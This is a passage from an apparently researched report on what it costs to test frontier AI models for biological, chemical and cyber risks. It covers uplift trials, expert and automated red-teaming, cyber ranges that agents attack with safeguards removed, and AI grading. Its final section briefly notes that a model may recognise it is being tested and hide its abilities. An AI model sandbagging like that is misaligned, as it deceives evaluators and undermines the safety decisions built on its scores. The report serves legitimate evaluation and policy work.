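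Academic researchers see a similar gap between human and computational studies. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues had fully planned a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". The first figure is at least 300 times the second, but they come from different people, and the first is for an unusually expensive kind of experiment. The second also appears to leave out researchers' salaries. Some computational papers cost far more than $1,000. *AutoformBench*, for example, spent $125,606 on its mathematics problems.

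The surveyed researchers rated lack of time as a bigger barrier than lack of funding, at 2.6 versus 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with human subjects and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can produce a good result in a few months.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity testing needs fewer people because the whole attack takes place on computers. Testers usually give the model a goal and a machine with hacking tools, then let it work alone as an agent. The agent types a command, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. This can use far more tokens than a chat with a person, partly because the model keeps rereading its earlier work.

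One such test is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. The agent has to steal data from a protected database by completing 32 steps across about 20 machines. The steps include finding passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

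AISI gives each agent up to 100 million tokens per run. That cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two models that anyone can download cost less, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hiring an expert for 20 hours to do the same work would cost $3,000 to $7,500, so even the most expensive of these runs costs less than 3% as much.

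One run is not enough, though, and testers often need a large token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents' success rates on short hacking tasks kept rising as the institute raised the limit. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped earlier would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do it.

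AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed limit understates the newest models' abilities the most. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges and found that performance rose steadily each time the compute was multiplied, without levelling off.

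Extra spending does not help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents with larger budgets solved more tasks on an attack benchmark, because they could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On a defence benchmark, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. AISI similarly explains that compute helps in some fields and not others because agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds.

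AISI's results can be used to estimate when compute becomes a major expense. Its suite has 96 short hacking tasks. The table below assumes five attempts at each task and a price of $0.85 per million tokens, which is what the $85 run works out to. The costs are maximums because an agent stops when it solves a task.

| Token limit per attempt | Maximum tokens for the suite | Maximum compute cost |
|---|---|---|
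| 2.5 million | 1.2 billion | $1,020 |
| 50 million | 24 billion | $20,400 |
| 100 million | 48 billion | $40,800 |

On The Future Society's assumptions, the developer would spend about $37,400 on 1.5 staff for a one-month assessment. Compute would cost far less than the staff at the lowest token limit, but could cost slightly more at the highest. AISI has found that the latest models still improve with limits above 100 million tokens, and testing several versions of the same model would multiply the compute cost further.

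### When repeated runs make compute expensive

Agent tests outside cybersecurity can cost thousands of dollars in compute. Hugging Face reports costs of up to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by using the web and other tools. PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for a second model that grades the work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt.

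One attempt per task can be misleading because agents are inconsistent. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight repeats. Running each task eight times would raise the Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. Compute would then cost more than the specialists in a typical red-teaming exercise.

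Some of this spending is avoidable. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the questions right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right. A high bill may therefore reflect a poor choice of model or of the software that runs it. But testers who want to find the limit of a model's abilities have to try several set-ups, because they cannot know in advance which will work best.

In July 2026, Axios reported that tests that can measure models' security skills were becoming prohibitively expensive as they used more compute. Testers also face usage limits, so even a tester who can afford a billion tokens may be unable to use them in the few days before a release.

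Testing for any particular ability may be expensive only temporarily. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough and timely testing of new models costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, but the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year. Testers who wait a year pay much less, but by then many other people can afford the same ability, including those the tests are meant to guard against.

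### The Zero Energy result

AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, is the strongest evidence that compute can be cheap even in a very hard test. It simulates a company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run cost $50. The older GPT-6 Astra had medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

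GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. Multiplying each model's median cost per run by its number of completed runs gives a total of roughly $6,700. This excludes unfinished runs and the failed attempts of a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Building the range cost far more than the compute. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI has not published the cost, but one engineer working full time for five months at $150 an hour would cost $130,000, about 19 times the compute cost of all the completed runs. A test that relied on buying unpublished software flaws would cost even more, since a single flaw can sell for $50,000 or more.

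The testers who complained to Axios may still be right, even though these runs cost little. Proving that a model can do something may be cheap, because the model stops using tokens once it succeeds. Showing that it cannot is more expensive, because testers have to keep raising the token limit until extra tokens stop helping, and then repeat the test. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two successful models, cost two and a half times as much per run as the other. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to Zero Energy than AISI intended, which may have made the runs shorter and cheaper.

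Usage limits can also restrict testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At the median pace, 12 runs in a row would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester with a slow, shared connection could not have done that, even though the 12 runs cost only about $2,000 in total.

### The largest cost in each kind of test

The compute figures below use the prices and assumptions above. "Reported" figures come from the organisations that ran the tests or from METR, and "calculated" figures are estimates.

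| Assessment | Largest cost | People and facilities | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a biology benchmark | Question writers and checkers | $0.4 million to $2.9 million (reported) | Small |
| Rerunning a biology benchmark | Compute | A little staff time | About $900 (calculated) |
| Expert red-teaming in biology or chemistry, 150 hours | Specialists and the developer's staff | $67,400 to $145,000 (calculated) | About $100 (calculated) |
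| Planning study the size of Amazon's | Specialist graders | $572,000 to $1.85 million (calculated) | Up to $37,000 (calculated) |
| Wet-lab trial the size of Active Site's | Participants, staff and laboratory | About $1.9 million (reported total) | $8,000 to $92,000 (calculated) |
| Building a cyber range | Security engineers | $130,000 per engineer for five months (calculated) | Small |
| One run on the Zero Energy range | Compute | A little staff time | $168 median for GPT-6.2 Astra (reported) |
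| Running 96 short hacking tasks, five attempts each | Staff at low token limits, compute at high ones | $37,400 for a month (calculated) | Up to $1,020 to $40,800 (calculated) |

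## How the cost grows with each new release

The costs given so far are for testing one model, or one group of models, once. Developers release several models a year, so their annual cost depends mainly on which tests they repeat for each one.

### A year with six releases

A simple model of the annual bill has two parts:

annual cost = (releases × red-teaming cost per release) + (trials × cost per trial)

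Suppose a developer releases six models a year and pays for 150 hours of expert red-teaming on each in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At the earlier estimate of $67,400 to $145,000 per field, that costs $202,200 to $435,000 per release, or $1.2 million to $2.6 million a year. Suppose also that each trial costs $1.9 million, the reported cost of Active Site's 2025 wet-lab trial. All the totals below are calculations.

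| Testing plan | Red-teaming | Trials | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming only | $1.2 million to $2.6 million | $0 | $1.2 million to $2.6 million |
| Red-teaming and two trials a year | $1.2 million to $2.6 million | $3.8 million | $5.0 million to $6.4 million |
| Red-teaming and one trial per release | $1.2 million to $2.6 million | $11.4 million | $12.6 million to $14.0 million |
| Red-teaming and two larger trials a year | $1.2 million to $2.6 million | $9.2 million to $17.4 million | $10.4 million to $20.0 million |

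The total depends far more on the number of trials than on the experts' hourly rate. Going from two trials a year to six adds $7.6 million, while going from the cheapest red-teaming to the most expensive adds $1.4 million.

The last row is based on trials large enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success, at the earlier estimate of $4.6 million to $8.7 million each. A developer with $11.4 million to spend would probably learn more from two of these larger trials than from six the size of the 2025 trial, because six small trials, each on a different model, would probably all be inconclusive. Pooling their results would hide any change between models.

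Repeat trials might cost a little less than the first. If they could skip the $235,675 of preparation that preceded the 2025 trial, six trials would cost about $10.2 million instead of $11.4 million. But Active Site offered participants about a third more in 2026 than the estimated pay for 2025, which would cancel most of the saving.

Six releases a year is a cautious assumption for at least one company. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. That is six models in less than six months, not counting the Fable versions, which according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) are the same underlying models as their Mythos counterparts. At 12 releases a year, running a trial for each would cost $22.8 million a year.

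That pace may not last. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer with only two releases a year would pay the same to test every model as to run a trial every six months.

### Which costs come back

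Developers pay for red-teaming again with each release because specialists have to question every new model. Hiring the same specialists again also lets them compare the new model with earlier ones. According to Anthropic, some experts who red-teamed Mythos 5 noticed that its citations were more accurate than those of models they had tested before.

Human exercises are harder to compare from one release to the next. In June, six pairs, each with a biologist and a language-model specialist, used Mythos 5 in an earlier version of Anthropic's 16-hour crop-disease exercise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate of 15 days from a similar 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2 in November. That exercise had new scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one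 about rare-earth metals, so the lower estimate does not show that the newer model was less useful.

The exercise also grew. Twelve people working 16 hours each is 192 hours, which would cost $28,800 to $72,000 at $150 to $375 an hour. The November exercise had 16 participants in each scenario, or 512 hours, which would cost $76,800 to $192,000. These estimates exclude graders' fees.

If specialists find that a model gives too much help in one field, the developer adds safeguards and pays them to test the model again. One such retest a year would add about 6% to the red-teaming bill in the table. Retesting is cheaper when the test is a fixed list of harmful requests, because software can resend them. Repeating a planning study costs more. For example, grading a full repeat of the radiological part of Amazon's study would cost an estimated $98,000 to $367,000.

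Safeguards often carry over from one release to the next. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI anticipates that most releases will need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and did the same for Opus 5.5. The cost rises again when a model crosses a threshold for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series, except that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to need the company's safeguards for high cybersecurity risk.

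Benchmarks are the easiest tests to reuse, since rerunning one can cost less than $1,000, but their results become less informative as models improve. According to Anthropic, experts averaged 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Opus 5 scored 0.59 and three earlier Anthropic models scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Models have also outscored experts on many other biology tests, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Replacing a benchmark as expensive as LAB-Bench every year would cost a developer $2.9 million a year, about three-quarters of the price of two trials.

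### When one trial can cover several models

METR's point that adding a model to a trial is easy holds if everyone in the AI arm shares the same models, but the result then shows only their combined effect. Two newer models joined the 2025 trial while it was running, so participants who attempted a task in the first weeks did so without them. (METR's count of four launches covers all frontier models that came out in that period, including ones the participants did not use.)

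A developer deciding whether to release its own model needs a separate study arm to estimate that model's effect, while a government tracking how the risk is changing may need only the combined effect of the models.

Testing each model in a separate arm costs much more than buying extra subscriptions. If the 2025 trial had tested the three companies' models separately, with 77 people in each AI arm and 77 in a shared internet arm, it would have needed 154 more people. At the earlier estimate of $5,000 each for pay and materials, the total would have risen from $1.9 million to about $2.7 million. If all costs had grown in proportion to the number of participants, it would have reached $3.8 million. Three independent trials would cost more, at $5.7 million, because each would need its own comparison group.

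Ranking the models against each other would take far more people. Suppose one model raises beginners' success on the core tasks from 6.6% to 9.2%, and another raises it to 13.2%. Telling them apart would take about 1,060 people per arm, using the earlier formula with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test. Showing that the better model beats the internet would take only 350 per arm. Three arms of 77 could reveal a model dramatically more helpful than the others, but not a moderate difference between them.

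METR also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe their performance as new models come out. Filling the 2025 laboratory all year would take six or seven groups of 153 people, or about 1,000 people. Their pay and materials would cost about $5 million, and staff and premises would add at least $1.1 million. That is a little over half the price of six separate trials. But each new model would get roughly one group, so each result would be as imprecise as the one from 2025.

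Over time, participants get better at using AI, and the comparison group gets better at finding good material online. People who run uplift studies told Paskov and colleagues in interviews that fast-changing models and users make results harder to interpret. A continuous trial would also help with this problem, since recruiting both arms throughout would at least let researchers compare people from the same month.

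### What current frameworks require

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a human uplift study for every release.

Before release, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning levels set in advance, on every model that its framework covers. It may also run "deep dives" for further evidence, which can include expert red-teaming and wet-lab studies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, decides whether a model needs a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below the warning levels, the group can conclude that no further work is necessary.

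The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but not every minor update. It covers an update if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly, or if OpenAI changes how people can use the model, for instance by publishing its weights (the numerical values that make it work). OpenAI says it drew this line because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests have to keep up.

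The division depends on automated tests clearly showing that a model is below a threshold, and in biology they increasingly cannot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with newer laws, keeps the same division. It describes how OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This saves the cost of a trial but adds the cost of safeguards, which also block some legitimate users' questions.

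Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic publishes its main risk assessment, a report covering all its public models, every three to six months. A new release needs its own risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model the company has already analysed publicly. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together. It does not specify how many human studies an analysis needs, and writes that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

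Anthropic also has less reason than it once did to pay for trials with beginners. It already applies safeguards on the assumption that its leading models can help beginners make known weapons, and it says the exact answer matters less in such cases. It has yet to settle whether the models can help people make new weapons, which requires more expensive trials with experts.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers some room to reuse results. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and uplift studies are among the methods signatories can choose. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has gone through the full assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on light benchmarks and have no known differences that would increase the risk. The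 signatory then does not need to bring in outside evaluators for that risk.

This allowance probably helps most with smaller or cheaper models, since a new frontier model usually scores higher than the last one. Even Opus 5, which Anthropic considered weaker than Mythos 5 on biological risk, might not have met the benchmark condition, because it scored 0.59 on the virology test and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

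### Which 2026 models had new human studies

Anthropic's system cards show how one developer applies such a policy. The table covers chemical and biological testing for five of the company's six releases between June and November. It leaves out Sonnet 5, which Anthropic says did not advance its frontier.

| Model | Release | New human testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Expert red-teaming, two small uplift trials and the 16-hour crop-disease exercise |
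| Opus 5 | 24 July | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Ratings by chemistry and biology experts and a 16-hour exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | An exercise whose results Anthropic later compared with those for Mythos 5.2 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | A 16-hour exercise with two scenarios |

For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It ruled out red-teaming sessions, uplift trials and other work with human participants, saying the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. On the estimates above, skipping expert red-teaming in biology and chemistry would save $134,800 to $290,000.

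The weak point in this reasoning is the evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model. On the automated biology tests, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic relied partly on a separate experiment, in which each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and nothing in the other. This is useful evidence about how the models work alone, but it comes from three runs, two of which used an early version of Opus 5. It also doesn't show how much Opus 5 would help an expert who could notice that it was stuck and redirect it.

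Human exercises can reveal things that automated tests miss. In the exercise for Mythos 5, two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might replace rare expertise. Six pairs are too few to be sure of the pattern, but none of the company's benchmarks compared people in this way.

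Even for the releases with new human testing, Anthropic ran nothing close to a $1.9 million trial. One of the two uplift trials for Mythos 5 had five teams of three, and the other had ten chemists, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Both were paper exercises, and the participants' own reports were an important part of the evidence. Anthropic's testing is therefore closest to the first row of the annual table, with frequent, fairly cheap expert judgement and no large trial of its own.

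Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Although no report in that exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, he objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its conclusion.

### Trials every six months

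METR proposes separating large trials from release schedules. Developers would keep running automated tests on each model, while researchers would run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. The trials would show whether the automated tests reliably predict what people can do with a model. For the developer with six releases, this option would cost $3.8 million, or less if companies share the expense.

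METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess the model's ability to do AI research. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, less than seven weeks before the release. An eight-week trial would not fit in either period, even if the laboratory and participants were ready on the first day. Planning adds months, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also found with their much smaller pilot.

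The proposal assumes that a developer can reverse a release decision. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards for everyone at once. METR thinks that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. It says the approach does not work when a release cannot be rolled back, when the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or when the wait for the next trial is too long.

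Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a release that a developer cannot take back, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot add safeguards to it afterwards. A company that publishes the weights of six frontier models a year would need a trial before each release, at $11.4 million, or would have to hold models back until the next six-monthly result. It could reduce that cost by testing only models that are clearly more capable than those already available to download.

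The wait can be long even for other developers. If trials start every six months, a model released just after one begins must wait six months for the next, and participants then need eight weeks to finish. Analysis would start about eight months after the model's release, by which time a developer with six releases a year would have released four more models. Trials every three months would cut the wait to about five months but double the annual cost to $7.6 million.

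Two trials a year would also be a slow way to check automated tests. Each trial would provide one comparison between a generation of models' benchmark scores and how much those models helped people. After two years, researchers would have four comparisons, and both the models and the participants would have changed between them. That might be enough to expose a badly misleading benchmark, but probably not to predict uplift precisely from a score. Active Site argues for repeating its trial regularly for a more modest purpose, to track how models and people's skill in using them develop.

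Finally, reversing a decision takes preparation. METR estimates that recent filters for CBRN requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company started building them only after a worrying trial result, the period of higher risk would last much longer than the gap between trials. METR therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards in advance and decide beforehand which results would trigger them. The annual model above excludes the cost of this engineering, and a developer that skipped the work would save little by running fewer trials.

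## Can the cost be shared or reduced?

Developers can share the cost of a trial, learn more from a completed trial, or automate some of the specialists' work. Sharing the cost loses the least evidence. The other two options replace observations of people with judgements about a model's answers, and in 2025 models' answers were a poor guide to what people could do.

### Splitting one trial

Funders including the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grant-maker, shared the cost of the 2025 wet-lab trial. The size of each grant does not appear to be public. METR suggests that companies could pool contributions for further trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them.

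The table shows what each of five developers would pay if they split the cost equally. All figures are calculated from the reported $1.9 million total and the earlier cost assumptions.

| Shared trial | Total cost | Share for each of five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 153 people, one AI arm using all five developers' models | $1.9 million | $380,000 |
| 461 people, a separate AI arm for each developer | $3.4 million to $5.7 million | $690,000 to $1.1 million |
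| 700 people, one AI arm using all five developers' models | $4.6 million to $8.7 million | $920,000 to $1.7 million |

Five developers that each planned a trial of the 2025 size could pay less and learn more by funding the 700-person trial together. A fifth of its cost is less than the cost of one trial of the 2025 size. The larger trial could also detect a doubling of beginners' success, which the 2025 trial would probably have missed.

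Sharing also saves staff, which METR considers harder to find than money. Five separate trials like the 2025 one would need five core teams of four people, each working for more than a year.

A shared trial would mainly lose detail about individual models. A single AI arm would show only the models' combined effect, and separate arms of about 77 people would give results as imprecise as those from 2025. The trial also cannot fit five developers' release schedules, so some would launch a new model just after it started.

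Companies may also hesitate to take part. According to Parry and colleagues, some of the models in the 2025 trial ran without their biosecurity safeguards. Normally only a model's developer can supply such a version, and it may not want to supply an unreleased model without safeguards to a project that its competitors help to pay for. Each company also has a reason to let the others pay, since it will learn the result anyway if the organisers publish it. A government institute could remove the need for companies to share the cost by paying for the trial itself, but it would still need them to provide the models.

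Smaller pieces of testing are easier to share. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, records a $37,000 grant to measure how well experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test when they work as a group. Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $18,550 for an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests. A human score does not depend on which model a developer is testing, so every developer can use it without paying to measure it again.

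### Reusing the 2025 transcripts

Researchers can also revisit an old trial to check whether newer models would have given its participants better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, did this with the 2025 trial. They reconstructed each participant's timeline, read the conversations with the models, and compared how 2026 models handled the same kinds of problem.

The researchers began with the DNA-joining task because part of it needs no laboratory skill. Before using any equipment, participants had to pick the right pieces from a bank of 17 and choose a method for joining them. A model can work this out from the sequences, and the researchers can check the choice against the participant's laboratory notebook.

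Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked up which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. The table is based on their counts.

| Result of the DNA-joining task | People in the AI arm |
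|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people who chose correctly, 12 of 56 (21%) went on to succeed by the original count, and 12 of 29 (41%) by the new one. Beginners were therefore better at the hands-on work than the first analysis implied, and more of them failed because of decisions they made on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models avoid several of the serious mistakes made by mid-2025 models and handle badly written questions much better.

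With better advice, about 32% of the AI arm might have joined the DNA, compared with 18% of the internet arm. This assumes that all 60 people would have used the right pieces and method, and that 41% of them, about 25 people, would have succeeded. It is a best case, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, a trial the size of the 2025 one would miss a difference this large about one time in three. Having a 90% chance of detecting it would take about 160 people per arm.

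The cost of the reanalysis is not public. Three months of full-time work by its four named authors at $150 an hour would have cost $312,000, about a sixth of the cost of the trial. Later rounds should cost less because the researchers have already found the decisions that mattered and can ask each new model the same questions.

This method gives no laboratory result. A model can answer an old question correctly, but nobody observes whether a beginner would have understood the answer, believed it and carried it out. The conversation would also have changed after the first good answer, so the participant's later questions no longer apply. The DNA choice is an especially favourable case, since Rodriguez and colleagues picked it partly because they expected models to be good at it. A transcript is much less useful for a step such as moving living cells, where success depends on the person's manual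 technique.

### Software that writes the questions

Software can save specialists' time in red-teaming by generating and scoring many test questions. One such tool is ARES, which the AI company Faculty built with SecureBio and funding from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Clarke (2026) explains in *Beyond manual red teaming* that an expert sometimes gets as little as 10 hours to explore a whole field of misuse, which is only enough to follow a few lines of questioning.

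Faculty tested ARES with seven biology experts from SecureBio. Each expert questioned two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, once with ARES and once in an ordinary chat window. The experts generated hundreds of conversations with ARES. Without it, they had a median of five per session, although some of those conversations ran to 50 messages.

ARES also tended to find more worrying answers, but not all the differences were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in how willing the models were to help with a dangerous aim. The comparison partly reflects the number of conversations, because the worst of 200 will usually look worse than the worst of five, even with the same model. Clarke acknowledges that higher scores may come from the test's set-up.

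The saving is smaller than the number of conversations suggests, because someone still has to read them. Spending ten minutes on each of 200 conversations would take an expert 33 hours and cost $5,000 to $12,500 at $150 to $375 an hour. Reading only the 20 that the software scored as most dangerous would cost $500 to $1,250, but the expert would miss any dangerous conversation that the software scored low. Participants in Faculty's test had mixed trust in the software's scoring.

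In the earlier example of a 150-hour assessment, halving the experts' testing time would save $11,250 to $28,125, or 17% to 19% of the total bill. The developer's staff, the preparation and the report would still cost the same. A developer could instead use the saved time for more testing.

Experts also found that questioning a model by hand worked better for creative lines of attack and for points that needed fine judgement. Faculty has not yet established how well the tool works on models with strong safeguards, which most frontier developers would need it to test.

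### AI as the first grader

Specialist graders were probably the largest expense in Amazon's planning study. Gupta and colleagues suggest using fewer of them by having an AI system score each plan first and human experts then check its scores.

Amazon's 709 plans needed at least four expert gradings each, or 2,836 in total. If an AI grader let Amazon use two experts per plan instead of four, except for 100 plans that four experts still graded without its help, the study would need 1,618 expert gradings. At one hour per grading, that would save $183,000 at the low hourly rate and $457,000 at the high one, or 43% of the minimum grading bill. The AI grader would cost about $5,300 if it used 100,000 tokens per plan at $75 per million tokens.

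The 100 plans are included because Gupta and colleagues warn that such a system would need careful calibration against fully human grading. In a large study, an AI grader's occasional errors in both directions do little harm, but a bias towards the style of AI-assisted plans is much more dangerous because it would show uplift that does not exist. On Amazon's 11-point scales, scoring every AI-assisted plan one point too high would alone produce a gain large enough to count as material.

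Bias in the other direction could hide a real danger. Experts checking the scores may not catch either error, since seeing a score before reading the plan may influence their judgment. Amazon could limit this by having experts commit to their own scores first, but the experts would then have to read the whole plan, which would remove most of the saving.

Published measurements of how often AI and expert graders agree on open-ended biology plans are hard to find. Faculty's software scored conversations rather than plans, but Clarke reports that its ratings still need to match expert judgement more closely. A fair standard is that an AI grader agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other, and that its errors are the same for every group in the study.

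### Do cheap tests predict what people can do?

Most of these savings assume that a cheap measurement, or proxy, is a good guide to what people can do with a model. The 2025 results give reason to doubt this. In the spring, o3 beat most virologists on written questions, but in the summer's wet-lab trial, the AI arm did no better than the internet arm on the core tasks.

Computer-based studies of people can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same period more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions and exercises. The laboratory trial used different novices and tasks, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But a developer that had only Zhang's results would have expected a much bigger effect in the laboratory trial.

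Amazon's study included an even cheaper measure. Software searched participants' conversations with the model for words typical of instructions, such as "procedure", together with scientific words, such as "gram". Amazon set its warning level at 70% of plans having at least one such conversation. The figure was between 96% and 98% in all four CBRN fields, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in only one. The software could detect technical instructions but not whether they improved the plans.

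Asking experts to predict the result is also cheap, but it failed too. Parry and colleagues found that the median virologist expected 40% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. People with a strong forecasting record but no special knowledge of the field were closer, at 16%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find about 7%, rising to 11% by 2030.

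Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos would pick it from a list of four cities. Similarly, a model that finds errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. The research group Epoch AI concluded that the biology tests it reviewed missed important physical obstacles, and that studies of people doing laboratory work were probably necessary to answer the strongest sceptics.

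However, the cheap tests may have failed in 2025 for two reasons, which matter for what testers should do next. If beginners failed because laboratory skill comes only with practice, no test of a model's answers can replace a trial. But a better test could have predicted their failure if the cause was that models answered vague questions badly. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues supports both explanations. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had chosen pieces or a method that could not work, and another 17 had chosen correctly but still failed at the bench.

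Two newer tests come closer to real laboratory work than multiple-choice questions do, but neither includes a beginner. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the charts in scientific papers leave out the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary laboratory work. Turner describes an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra by Sequitur Research, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

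Developers could also spend less on maintaining benchmarks. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, while a group of difficult ones still does. A developer could drop the easy tasks and pay only for new hard ones. This keeps a benchmark useful for comparing models, but does not show that a higher score means more help for a person.

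### What a substitute would have to show

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes that researchers look for "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. A few good trials would establish which cheap tests track uplift, and developers would then run those tests on every model. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough statistical power costs millions. METR's estimate for LAB-Bench, $2.9 million, is well above SecureBio's range for benchmarks.

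A proxy would have to predict how much a model changes people's success, not just rank the models correctly. Researchers should write down the prediction before the trial starts so that they cannot adjust it afterwards. They also need trials with different outcomes, including at least one with a clear effect, to tell whether a proxy detects danger. The 2025 trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, so a test that always predicted "no uplift" would have passed.

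The test should also use questions as beginners ask them, with missing details and blurred photographs. Transcripts from past trials already contain such questions. A test built from them would come closer to measuring the advice people actually receive, and it could cover the steps where participants went wrong.

The test would also have to stay reliable once companies' decisions depended on it. SecureBio notes that answers can leak into training data, developers can tune a model to the test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testers may also fail to get the model's best work out of it. Private questions and outside testers reduce some of these risks, but they also mean that fewer people can check whether the test is any good.

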